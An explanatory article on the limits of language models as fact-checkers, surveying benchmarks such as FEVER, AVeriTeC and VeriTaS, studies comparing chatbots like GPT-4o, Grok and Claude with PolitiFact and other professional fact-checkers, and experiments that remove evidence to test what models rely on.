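# The limits of language models as fact-checkers

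## What does checking a fact involve, and how are language models tested on it?

Fact-checking means finding out whether a claim is true. A claim is a statement about the world that someone presents as true and that evidence can support or contradict. Newspapers and publishers check their own articles before printing them, and separate organisations, such as PolitiFact and Snopes in the United States and Full Fact in Britain, check what politicians and social media users say in public. A single check can take a professional several hours or days, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of fact-checking organisations worldwide at about 160.

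That shortage led computer scientists to try to automate the job, in recent years mostly with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Millions of people already use chatbots to verify things they have read, as DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. Chatbots answer many general-knowledge questions well, but checking a claim takes more than recalling an answer, as an invented example shows.

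### The steps of a fact-check

Suppose a councillor says: "The new bus lane cut accidents by a fifth and was the council's best decision."

A checker begins by picking out what to check. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues describe a scheme that Full Fact developed for this, with seven categories. The councillor's sentence falls into three of them. The statement that accidents fell by a fifth is a "quantity", and the statement that the bus lane caused the fall belongs under "correlation or causation". The statement that the lane was the council's best decision is "not a claim", because it expresses an opinion. Full Fact's volunteers had to put each sentence into exactly one category, so a checker would have to split this one first. The checker also has to fill in what the councillor left out, such as which road and which years.

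The next step is to find evidence. For the figure, the obvious source is the police record of collisions on that road. In its statement of methods, *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, PolitiFact tells its reporters to go to government reports, academic studies and other original documents and not to rely on second-hand accounts.

The checker then judges the sources. A council press release and a newspaper article that repeats it count as one report, and the council has an interest in the answer. Automated systems have often skipped this step. Guo and colleagues point out that most of them assume Wikipedia or search results can be trusted, so "true" comes to mean "agrees with the source". They therefore prefer the verdicts "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" when a system has not assessed whether its evidence is reliable.

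Comparing the evidence with the claim takes a different test for each part of the councillor's sentence:

- **The figure** needs a lookup and some arithmetic. If the police recorded 50 accidents in the year before the lane opened and 40 in the year after, the fall is 10 out of 50, or a fifth. But if the average over the previous five years was 42, the fall from that average is only about 5%, and the checker has to decide which comparison is fair.
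- **The causal claim** needs a comparison with what would have happened without the lane. Traffic may have thinned, or the city may have lowered the speed limit in the same month. If accidents fell by a fifth on similar roads with no bus lane, the lane probably did little.
- **The opinion** has no test of this kind. A checker can examine facts that the councillor offers in its support, but no record settles which decision was best.

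The final steps are the verdict and the explanation. A checker who rates each part separately might call the figure supported, return "not enough evidence" on the cause, and give the opinion no verdict. The explanation has to show how the evidence leads to the verdict, including any assumptions. When a machine writes the explanation, it can convince a reader without reflecting how the system arrived at its answer, a problem Guo and colleagues describe as the difference between plausibility and faithfulness.

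### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model works on text in pieces, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible next piece is. The software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model so that its predictions fit a very large body of writing, and further training steers it towards answers that people find useful. A reasoning model has had additional training to write out intermediate steps before it answers, but it produces those steps in the same way.

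A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its training alone, without consulting a document (the numbers adjusted in training are called parameters). This is enough to name the capital of France. The training text may have contained nothing about accidents on a particular road in one town, but the model can still produce a fluent sentence with a number in it. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) reports a similar case with gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Asked about the vitamins in a cup of dandelion greens, the model returned the correct verdict, "supported", but backed it with a statement that the US Department of Agriculture had never made.

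Most systems address this problem with retrieval. A search finds documents, such as the police figures, and the software adds them to the model's input before the model answers. A wrong verdict can then come from the search returning the wrong documents or from the model misreading good ones.

Researchers separate these causes by varying what the model receives. DeVerna and colleagues gave models a claim and the name of the person who made it, then compared the results with those from models that could search the web and from runs that included summaries of professional fact-checks. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) removed search and gave each model a fixed packet that mixed the right evidence with passages about other claims. In another run they withheld the right evidence to test for abstention, which means declining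 to give a verdict.

The quality of the search matters a great deal, at least for older models. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, on four sets of claims. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when they replaced the documents from a simple keyword search with evidence that human annotators had chosen. The gain would have been smaller if they had started with a better search engine.

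### FEVER, PolitiFact's scale and AVeriTeC

To test a model on fact-checking, researchers need a stock of claims with verdicts already attached. Three such collections recur throughout the literature.

The 185,445 claims in *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) are artificial. Annotators wrote claims from sentences on popular Wikipedia pages and then altered them, for example by negating them, swapping one name for another or making them more specific. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info", and for the first two labels they marked the sentences that justified the label. The instructions were strict about what counts as proof. For example, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships.

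Thorne and colleagues built their first system for FEVER from a word-matching search and a small neural network. It gave the right verdict on 50.91% of claims, and on 31.87% when it also had to return the right evidence. These results predate ChatGPT by more than four years and don't show how well present models perform. A more lasting limitation is that FEVER is designed to count Wikipedia as correct, so a system never has to judge a source.

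Journalists at PolitiFact have rated American political statements since 2007, using six grades defined in *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013): True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire, which is for falsehoods that are also ridiculous. PolitiFact does not check opinions, and it gives a statement with several parts one overall grade. Under these definitions, the factual part of the bus-lane sentence could be rated either Half True, for a statement that is "partially accurate but leaves out important details", or Mostly False, for one with "an element of truth" that "ignores critical facts".

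Researchers test models by asking them to grade statements that PolitiFact has already graded. DeVerna and colleagues collected 24,611 of these statements and added "not enough information" to PolitiFact's six grades so that a model could abstain. Accuracy depends heavily on how many grades the researchers keep. In early work that DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy when the grades were reduced to true and false, but between 10% and 47% on individual grades of the full scale.

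AVeriTeC pairs real claims with recorded evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues took 4,568 claims from the articles of 50 fact-checking organisations, discarding opinions and predictions. Annotators added missing context to each claim, then broke the check into questions and answered them using the web. For the bus lane, one question would be how many accidents the police recorded in the year before it opened. The annotators could not use the fact-checking article as evidence, and their search tool was meant to exclude anything published after the claim. A different annotator then gave a verdict based only on the questions and answers. If it differed from the first annotator's verdict, the claim got a second attempt, and the researchers dropped it if the verdicts still differed.

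A claim can receive one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving something out. For example, it would apply if a council boasted that accidents had fallen on one road when they had fallen just as much on every other road in the city.

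A system earns credit on AVeriTeC only if its verdict is correct and its evidence is good enough. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' 2023 system, which combined Google searches with small language models, scored 0.15 out of 1, and gpt-3.5-turbo without search scored 0.10. But the measure was harsh, because it compared the wording of a system's evidence with the wording of the annotators' evidence. When two groups of human annotators worked on the same claims, their evidence matched at only 0.22 on average, below the 0.25 cutoff that a system had to reach.

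The 2025 AVeriTeC competition replaced the wording comparison with one done by a language model, but still counted a verdict only when the evidence passed a threshold (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). The winning system scored 0.33, according to the leaderboard in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025). Entrants could use only openly available models and had a minute per claim, so this score doesn't show the most that the best models of the time could achieve, let alone those of late 2026.

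### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the model's verdict matches the reference verdict. It is easily inflated when most of the claims have the same verdict. If 90 of 100 claims are false and 10 are true, a model that answers "false" every time without reading anything is 90% accurate.

Macro F1 exposes this. For each label one first works out two shares. Precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that were right, and recall is the share of the claims deserving the label that received it. The F1 score combines them:

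F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model answers "false" for all 100 claims, 90 of which are false. Its precision on that label is 90/100 = 0.9 and its recall is 90/90 = 1, so its F1 is 1.8/1.9, or about 0.95. It finds none of the ten true claims, so its F1 for "true" is 0. Macro F1 is the plain average over the labels, so the ten true claims count as much as the ninety false ones, and the model scores (0.95 + 0)/2, or about 0.47.

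Real tests are lopsided in the same way. In AVeriTeC's development set, the 500 claims on which builders try out their systems, 61% are labelled "refuted". A program that always answered "refuted" would have an accuracy of 61%, but a macro F1 of only about 0.19 because there are four labels. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o without evidence had an accuracy of 53.2% on those 500 claims, lower than that of the constant answer. In the same comparison, HerO, a fact-checking system built on Llama 3.1 70B, reached 75.2%. Pavlíček and colleagues report that a small model in an earlier experiment of theirs was also right less often than a constant answer would have been.

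The two measures can also differ widely for a good system. Usmanova and colleagues measured an accuracy of 71% on AVeriTeC for Sanctuary, the runner-up in the 2025 competition, but a macro F1 of only 0.48, because the system did much better on common labels than on rare ones. They also tested a simple statistical program that saw only the words of the claim and no evidence. It was right on 55% of the AVeriTeC claims and on 60% of a set of social media claims about the climate, compared with Sanctuary's 37% on the climate set. Some of what looks like fact-checking skill in a test score may therefore come from recognizing how false claims tend to be worded.

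Both measures treat all mistakes the same. A model that answers True loses as much when PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly True as when it rated the claim Pants on Fire. Neither measure accounts for how confident the model was.

### How good a standard is a professional's verdict?

All these scores measure agreement with people, who also choose which claims to check. PolitiFact picks statements that are newsworthy, likely to spread and likely to make a listener wonder whether they are true. Journalists prefer to check false or misleading claims, which is why 62% of AVeriTeC's test claims are refuted. This preference varies between organisations. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) compared articles from 2016 to 2022 and found that claims rated true or mostly true made up 29% of Snopes's checks and 11% of PolitiFact's. A model's score on such claims may not carry over to the statements people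 paste into a chatbot, most of which no journalist would have picked.

Choosing between labels is also partly a matter of judgement. At PolitiFact, three editors vote on each grade, and two votes decide it. The discussion before the vote covers whether the statement could be read another way and how the organisation has treated similar ones. Adair acknowledges that "reasonable people can reach different conclusions about a claim".

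The same comparison found 749 claims that Snopes and PolitiFact had apparently both checked. The two gave identical ratings to 521 of them, or 69.6%. Agreement rises to roughly three quarters after excluding 57 pairs that turned out to be about slightly different claims. Most of the remaining differences came from the available labels or from emphasis. Snopes rated a supposed 21% pay rise for members of Congress False, while PolitiFact chose Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. In 13 cases, Snopes had found a claim unproven and PolitiFact was able to debunk it. Only one pair was a real contradiction, and it depended on whom a politician had meant by "anyone". Since professional fact-checkers rarely disagree about the facts, a model that rates a claim true when they rated it false has most likely made a mistake, but a model whose rating is one step off may have done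 no worse than a second newsroom would.

Research datasets add their own errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) examined 1,749 test items and judged 6.7% of them mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous, enough to change which models came out ahead. *DeepFact* (2026) inspected 36 cases in which its checking system disagreed with the reference label, and attributed 32 of them to doubtful labels or unclear claims. That count may be generous, because the developers were judging their own system. Usmanova and colleagues relabelled a sample of errors and found that their two annotators agreed only moderately. They treat any gap of less than about five points between systems as noise.

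## How often do chatbots agree with professional fact-checkers?

Estimates range from about 25% of the time to more than 90%, with both extremes coming from one study. DeVerna and colleagues found that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, matched PolitiFact's rating on 27% of statements when it answered without outside sources. A version with web search matched it on 92% when the researchers also supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles. Most results for other claims and newer models fall between these two figures.

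### Fifteen models and six grades

DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, the newest from March 2025. Each model had to pick a grade on PolitiFact's scale or abstain. The comparison of all 15 covers 6,137 statements that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and October 2024. The cheaper models also ran on a set twice that size and scored about the same.

Every model first answered from memory, or with its own web search if it had one. In further runs, the researchers added summaries of PolitiFact articles that a separate search picked from a database of about 24,000. They call this curated retrieval. The table shows macro F1 for some of the models. The curated retrieval scores are from runs with six summaries.

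| Model | Memory only | Own web search | Summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

Answering from memory, the standard models had macro F1 scores between 0.14 and 0.32. An abstention counted as a wrong answer. PolitiFact had rated 31% of the statements False, so a program that always answered "False" would have been right more often than GPT-4o, although its macro F1 would have been only 0.08.

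Reasoning models did little better. OpenAI's o1 gained 0.12 over GPT-4o, but o3-mini gained only 0.01, and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.03 below the standard one. These are all early reasoning models, and they were tested without access to outside sources, so writing out intermediate steps could not supply facts they had never learned, such as a budget figure.

Web search had very uneven effects, though DeVerna and colleagues' description of the gains as moderate is fair as an average. GPT-4o's score nearly tripled, while both Gemini models they tested with search did slightly worse than without it. Gemini 2.0 Flash cited a web page in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so it may hardly have searched at all. Search seems to have hurt GPT-4o mini's performance: the model scored 0.89 with the summaries alone and 0.81 when it could also search.

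### What the search models cited

GPT-4o with search included at least one link in 64% of its answers. In 46% of them it linked to the article in which PolitiFact had checked the statement. Fact-checking sites were the most common type of source, ahead of news outlets and government websites. After PolitiFact, the most cited sources included FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN.

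DeVerna and colleagues checked the cited websites against ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites for reliability. Nearly 99% were rated generally credible, according to Stanford's summary of the study, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

The citations also leaned left. The researchers measured this with a dataset that scores websites by who shared their links on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, from −1 for sites that only Democrats shared to +1 for sites that only Republicans shared. The citations clustered around −0.3, which is PolitiFact's score. The lean remained when the researchers excluded PolitiFact.

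DeVerna and colleagues offer two explanations for the left lean in the cited sources and do not choose between them. The model or its search engine may favour left-leaning outlets. Or the most accurate outlets may happen to be ones that Democrats share more, so a system that selected sources only for accuracy would show the same lean. There is also some doubt about the measure, because it describes a site's audience rather than what the site publishes. Testing the two explanations would require comparing the pages a model cited with all the relevant pages it could have cited, but the study recorded only the citations. It also did not examine whether the lean in sources affected the verdicts.

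### Is access to information the main limit?

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited by their access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their main evidence is the high scores with summaries. But the researchers included PolitiFact's verdict in GPT-3.5's instructions for writing each summary, then added the verdict in words at the end. For 98% of the statements, the six summaries that the model received included the matching one. To score well, a model had to recognise the matching summary and copy the grade.

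The 0.90 score therefore partly measures finding and copying. Some models could not do even that reliably. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored only 0.38. GPT-4o with search and summaries identified 64% of the Pants on Fire statements and probably rated most of the others False, since it gave too many False verdicts. When the matching summary was missing, the models often gave a grade instead of abstaining, but such cases were too rare to measure this well.

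The study has no run in which a model received PolitiFact's evidence without PolitiFact's verdict. The runs with web search don't substitute for one, since GPT-4o linked to the PolitiFact article in nearly half of its answers.

*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) is a better test. It collects claims from 104 fact-checking organisations and adds new ones every quarter. Its newest part holds 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, after the training data of every tested model had ended. Each model ran once from memory and once with the same search tool, which allowed up to five Google searches per claim. The tool discarded everything published after the claim first appeared, including nearly every article that debunked it, so the models had to work from evidence rather than someone else's verdict.

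The table shows the share of claims each model labelled correctly. The three possible labels were roughly "acceptable", "not acceptable" and "not enough information". Half the claims are acceptable and half are not, so a model that always chose "acceptable" would score about 50%.

| Model | Memory only | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
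| Gemma 4 (31B) | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 69.8% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.2% | 50.2% |

The left-hand column is an imperfect measure of skill because a model gets no credit for abstaining on an event it cannot know about, even though abstaining may be the sensible answer.

Access to search clearly matters, since Claude Opus 4.6 gained 27 points from it without being able to look up the verdict. But GPT-4o had the same search tool and finished 30 points lower, so the difference must come from how the models searched and how they interpreted the pages they found.

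Many of the claims come with pictures or videos, which might have put the older model at a disadvantage. Rothermel and colleagues also report results for text-only claims, using an error score on which 0 is perfect and always abstaining would score about 1. Search reduced Claude Opus 4.6's error on these claims from 0.36 to 0.20, but GPT-4o's only from 0.56 to 0.55.

That result suggests that much of GPT-4o's large 2025 gain in the PolitiFact study came from looking up PolitiFact's answer. The same family of models improved a great deal when it could find published fact-checks and hardly at all when it could not. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different search tools and different claims. By early 2026, the better models could do considerably more with raw evidence.

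The models still made serious mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error of any model with search. Rothermel and colleagues equate its score to completely reversing the verdict on one claim in every 22 and judging the rest perfectly. They would want that error to fall by nearly half before calling a system acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models than those in the table.

Some features of the test may affect the scores. Fact-checkers publish few "true" verdicts, so language models wrote most of the acceptable claims by correcting false ones. Rothermel and colleagues found no clear evidence that this made them easier to spot. GPT-5.2 was right on 66% of the corrected claims and 71% of the acceptable claims that people had made. Regularly updated tests like this one also include new claims that a model can verify from what it learned earlier. According to *Novel Claim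 or Déjà Vu?*, these make up 17% to 29% of the claims and inflate the results.

### PolitiFact claims and newer models

No one appears to have repeated the whole PolitiFact study, with all six grades and web search, on models released since mid-2025. Some smaller experiments have done part of this.

In October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki tested seven commercial models on 800 PolitiFact statements for *From Leniency to Suspicion*, mainly to find out whether the job of the person posting a statement affects the verdict. They left out statements with the two middle grades, Half True and Mostly False, and asked only for "true" or "false". The models could not search and did little or no reasoning. As a side result, they report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true statements that a model calls true and the share of false statements that it calls false. Guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5.4 mini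 scored 0.62, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.63, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with 0.79. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 fell between these values.

These scores are modest for a choice between two clear-cut labels, especially since the statements come from a collection that dates back to 2017. But the models were tested without their most useful tools, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a chatbot that can search would do.

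The two weakest models called 68% to 70% of the true statements false. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found a milder tendency to do this in GPT-5.4 mini. With 2,159 PolitiFact claims sorted into two classes, the model correctly classified 92% of the false or mostly false ones but only 52% of the true or mostly true ones. A different cutoff raised the second figure to 66% while barely lowering the first.

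A model that often fails to recognise true claims can still score well on a fact-checker's archive, because few of the claims in it are true. Suppose a model recognises 31% of true claims and 93% of false ones, which is about what GPT-5.4 mini's October score implies. It would be right on about 86 of every 100 claims if 11 were true, but on only 62 if half were true.

The second mixture may be closer to what people actually ask about. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied posts on X that users had asked Grok to verify. Grok is X's built-in chatbot, and anyone can call on it by replying to a post with a question such as "is this true?". Among 19,042 posts from early 2026 that received a definite answer, Grok judged 51.4% to be true. That figure relies on Grok's own judgments, but when Wack and Warren tested a sample of the posts with a search-based model from Perplexity, another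 AI company, it agreed with about four in five of Grok's definite answers.

Scores can be very high when a test includes search and published fact-checks. *Althea* (2026), a study of a tool for checking claims, submitted ten fact-checked claims to general-purpose products. ChatGPT with GPT-5 was right on all ten, Google's AI Mode on nine and Perplexity on eight. Ten claims are too few to rank the products.

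### Grok and the fact-checkers who disagreed with each other

Professional fact-checkers may disagree with each other, which would make agreement with any one of them a hard standard for a chatbot. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) therefore measured agreement among fact-checkers as well as between fact-checkers and bots. They collected 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks that X users addressed to Grok or Perplexity's bot between February and September 2025. For a sample of 100 posts, they compared the bots' ratings with those of human fact-checkers.

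Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. Both rates were significantly lower than the 64.0% rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The rates for versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its API were not significantly lower.

Wack and Warren cite newer figures from the same project that show a smaller gap for Grok. Across 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with three hired professionals 57.9% of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. With so few posts, the 1.4-point difference could easily be due to chance. The often-quoted comparison of about 55% with 64% comes from a smaller sample and makes Grok look worse, relative to people, than the newer figures do.

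Both human figures are lower than the 69.6% of shared claims on which Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings. Differences in the material probably explain part of the gap. Newsrooms choose claims they can settle and may spend days on one. The Grok study used whatever posts users had questioned, which can include jokes, predictions and half-finished arguments. Raters must first decide what such a post is claiming, and two careful people may disagree about that.

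Low agreement among professionals also limits what can be concluded from a chatbot's score. If professionals agree with each other on six posts in ten, a bot that agrees with them on slightly fewer performs much like another professional on that measure. This doesn't show that the bot is usually right, or that it makes the same kinds of mistakes as professionals. On posts that both rated, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false, so at least one of them was badly wrong.

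Renault and colleagues also found that both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier studies with professional fact-checkers and ordinary people found the same pattern. Part of the political lean in the bots' ratings may therefore come from the posts rather than the bots, although the human raters and the bots could also share a bias.

Grok often gives no specific source that a user could check. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30% of its replies named a source or gave a link, 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no support.

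### Two tests from August 2026

Two investigations that came out in August 2026 seem to contradict each other. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots "did surprisingly well". Full Fact listed 39 major errors and warned people not to treat chatbots as fact-checkers.

NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, such as a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with access to the web.

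An answer counted as a success only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the premise or the sourcing accurately somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. Some of the remaining answers were muddled rather than plainly wrong. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI also said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph.

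NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. A results page failed if all its relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically, and a chatbot failed if its answer did not challenge the falsehood at all. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links below them, though they debunked most of the stories overall. Google's summaries did well, Microsoft Bing's failed more often than not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

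From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters tested chatbots on the claims they were checking. They wrote a neutral question about each claim and put it to several models shortly before publishing their article, then again afterward. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5.

Of the 39 errors in the first five months, 33 came before publication and six after. Several models described a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok and ChatGPT misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as footage from Tel Aviv. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled real footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

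The contrast comes much more from the claims tested than from the choice of companies, since Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini appear in both tests. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story in NPR's test, and some of the stories had been circulating for months, so a chatbot with web search had a good chance of finding a correction. Full Fact asked its questions before its own correction existed. NPR cites research by Wack and others which found that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, as is often the case in the first days of a story.

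The two tests also covered different kinds of material. NPR's questions were about events that a chatbot could look up in news reports. At least 27 of the 33 early errors in Full Fact's test concerned a picture or video, where the task is to work out whether it is genuine and where it comes from. A text search may not help with that, and nearly all the models in Rothermel and colleagues' test did worst on claims with videos. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts rather than the image or video files.

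The NPR and Full Fact results differ partly because of the products tested and how the answers were counted. NPR's partners typed their questions into the ordinary chatbots, while Full Fact used the companies' programming interfaces, which may behave differently. Google said that Full Fact had tested outdated models and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when corrections for many of the claims were already online, so the check shows little about how Gemini would have answered earlier. Full Fact also didn't publish how many questions it asked, so its list shows that serious errors happen but not how often. A benchmark now in development may eventually provide an error rate.

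Full Fact's second round of questions supports the timing explanation. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer once the article was online, and several answers to other questions cited Full Fact's work. But two Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of Earth as a genuine photograph from the Artemis II moon mission. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but wrongly added that he was not the mayor.

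NewsGuard's other audits show how much results depend on the choice of claims, models and scoring rules. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* describes an audit from a year earlier, in which Western chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers, up from 18% in August 2024. Over the same year, the share of questions that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and the share they answered correctly, without repeating the falsehood, rose from 51% to 65%.

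## Why can a model that knows a subject still misjudge a claim about it?

Thousands of texts describe Queen as a British rock band formed in London. A language model trained on them can answer general questions about the band by repeating what the texts have in common. The claim that Queen formed in London in 1971 matches those texts in almost every word, but it is false because the band formed in 1970. To judge it correctly, a model has to compare the exact wording with evidence about the date, and a model that knows a lot about Queen may still fail to do this.

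In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's verdict can depend on a claim's wording. They took 85 claims that every model they tested had judged correctly and had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite each one to mean the opposite. Judging the new claims required the same facts, but average accuracy fell from 100% to 68%. Wording probably accounts for only part of the drop. Some of the original correct answers will have been lucky guesses, so scores would have fallen somewhat on any second test, and o4-mini may have reversed some claims badly.

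### General knowledge and exact rules

Government guidance is full of rules that depend on exact conditions. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) wrote *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. They generated about 22,000 questions with reference answers from GOV.UK, the British government's website. They put 7,355 of the questions to seven models and a sample of 500 to four OpenAI models. None of the 11 could search the web.

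A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into single statements and checked them against the reference answer. Each answer's score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of its statements that the reference supports with the share of the reference that it covers. Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but an average of only 0.81, because most of its answers matched the guidance almost completely and a minority were very poor.

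The Open Data Institute found that GPT-OSS-20B misdescribed Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died. The model said that only the guardian of a child who had died could claim it. In another example, Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. Each model had roughly correct information about what the benefit was for but got a condition wrong. The models almost never declined to answer, with a highest abstention rate of 1.4%.

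A low score does not always mean that an answer was false, because a true statement counted as unsupported if the reference had left it out. The answers contained, on average, 5 to 17 more statements than the reference. The Open Data Institute also says that accuracy dropped when researchers forced the models to be concise. The researchers did this by showing the models three sample answers. Six models then wrote less, and five of them scored lower, each by less than five points.

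A chatbot built for the purpose may do better. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the answer accuracy of the government's assistant rose from 76% to 90%, though this result comes from a different test.

### Removing the evidence

A model that gives the right verdict when shown a document may have used the document or remembered the answer, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. Removing the decisive passage helps to tell them apart, because a verdict that depended on the passage should change to "not enough evidence".

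Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the evidence all at once, but Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed it in stages in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They gave a model a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. Four times, they deleted the sentences the model had cited and asked again. Annotators had labelled every claim either supported or refuted, so the original list always contained enough evidence for a verdict.

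The table shows how often each model's verdict matched the annotators', calculated from the ratios that Deng and colleagues report. After the removals, a lower figure is better. The SciFact dataset pairs scientific claims with research paper abstracts.

| Model | FEVER, all sentences | FEVER, one removal | FEVER, four removals | SciFact, four removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 39% | 19% | 1% |
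| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 27% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% | 6% |

Three of the four models lost more than half of their correct FEVER verdicts after a single removal. For those three, Deng and colleagues go too far in concluding that the models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence.

Some verdicts may also have survived the first removal because supporting evidence remained in the text, a possibility Deng and colleagues acknowledge. The models had cited only 65% to 70% of the sentences that FEVER's annotators had marked, and the annotators had marked enough sentences to justify a verdict, not every sentence that could.

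The later rounds help to separate the two explanations, because leftover evidence runs out as the model cites it and loses it, while what the model remembers from training stays. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen 2.5 32B kept almost none of their original verdicts after four rounds, so memory probably explains little of their persistence. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B still gave the original verdict on a fifth to a quarter of FEVER claims, so memory is the likelier explanation for them. Far fewer verdicts survived on SciFact, which also fits, since a model is less likely to have memorised a research finding than a fact from a popular Wikipedia page.

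If a model gives the same verdict after the supporting sentence is removed from a document, the verdict may well be correct, but the model can no longer show why. In one example, a small Llama model was checking the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. Without the supporting sentence, it still answered "supported" and cited an unrelated sentence. A reader who trusted the citation would think the document confirmed the claim.

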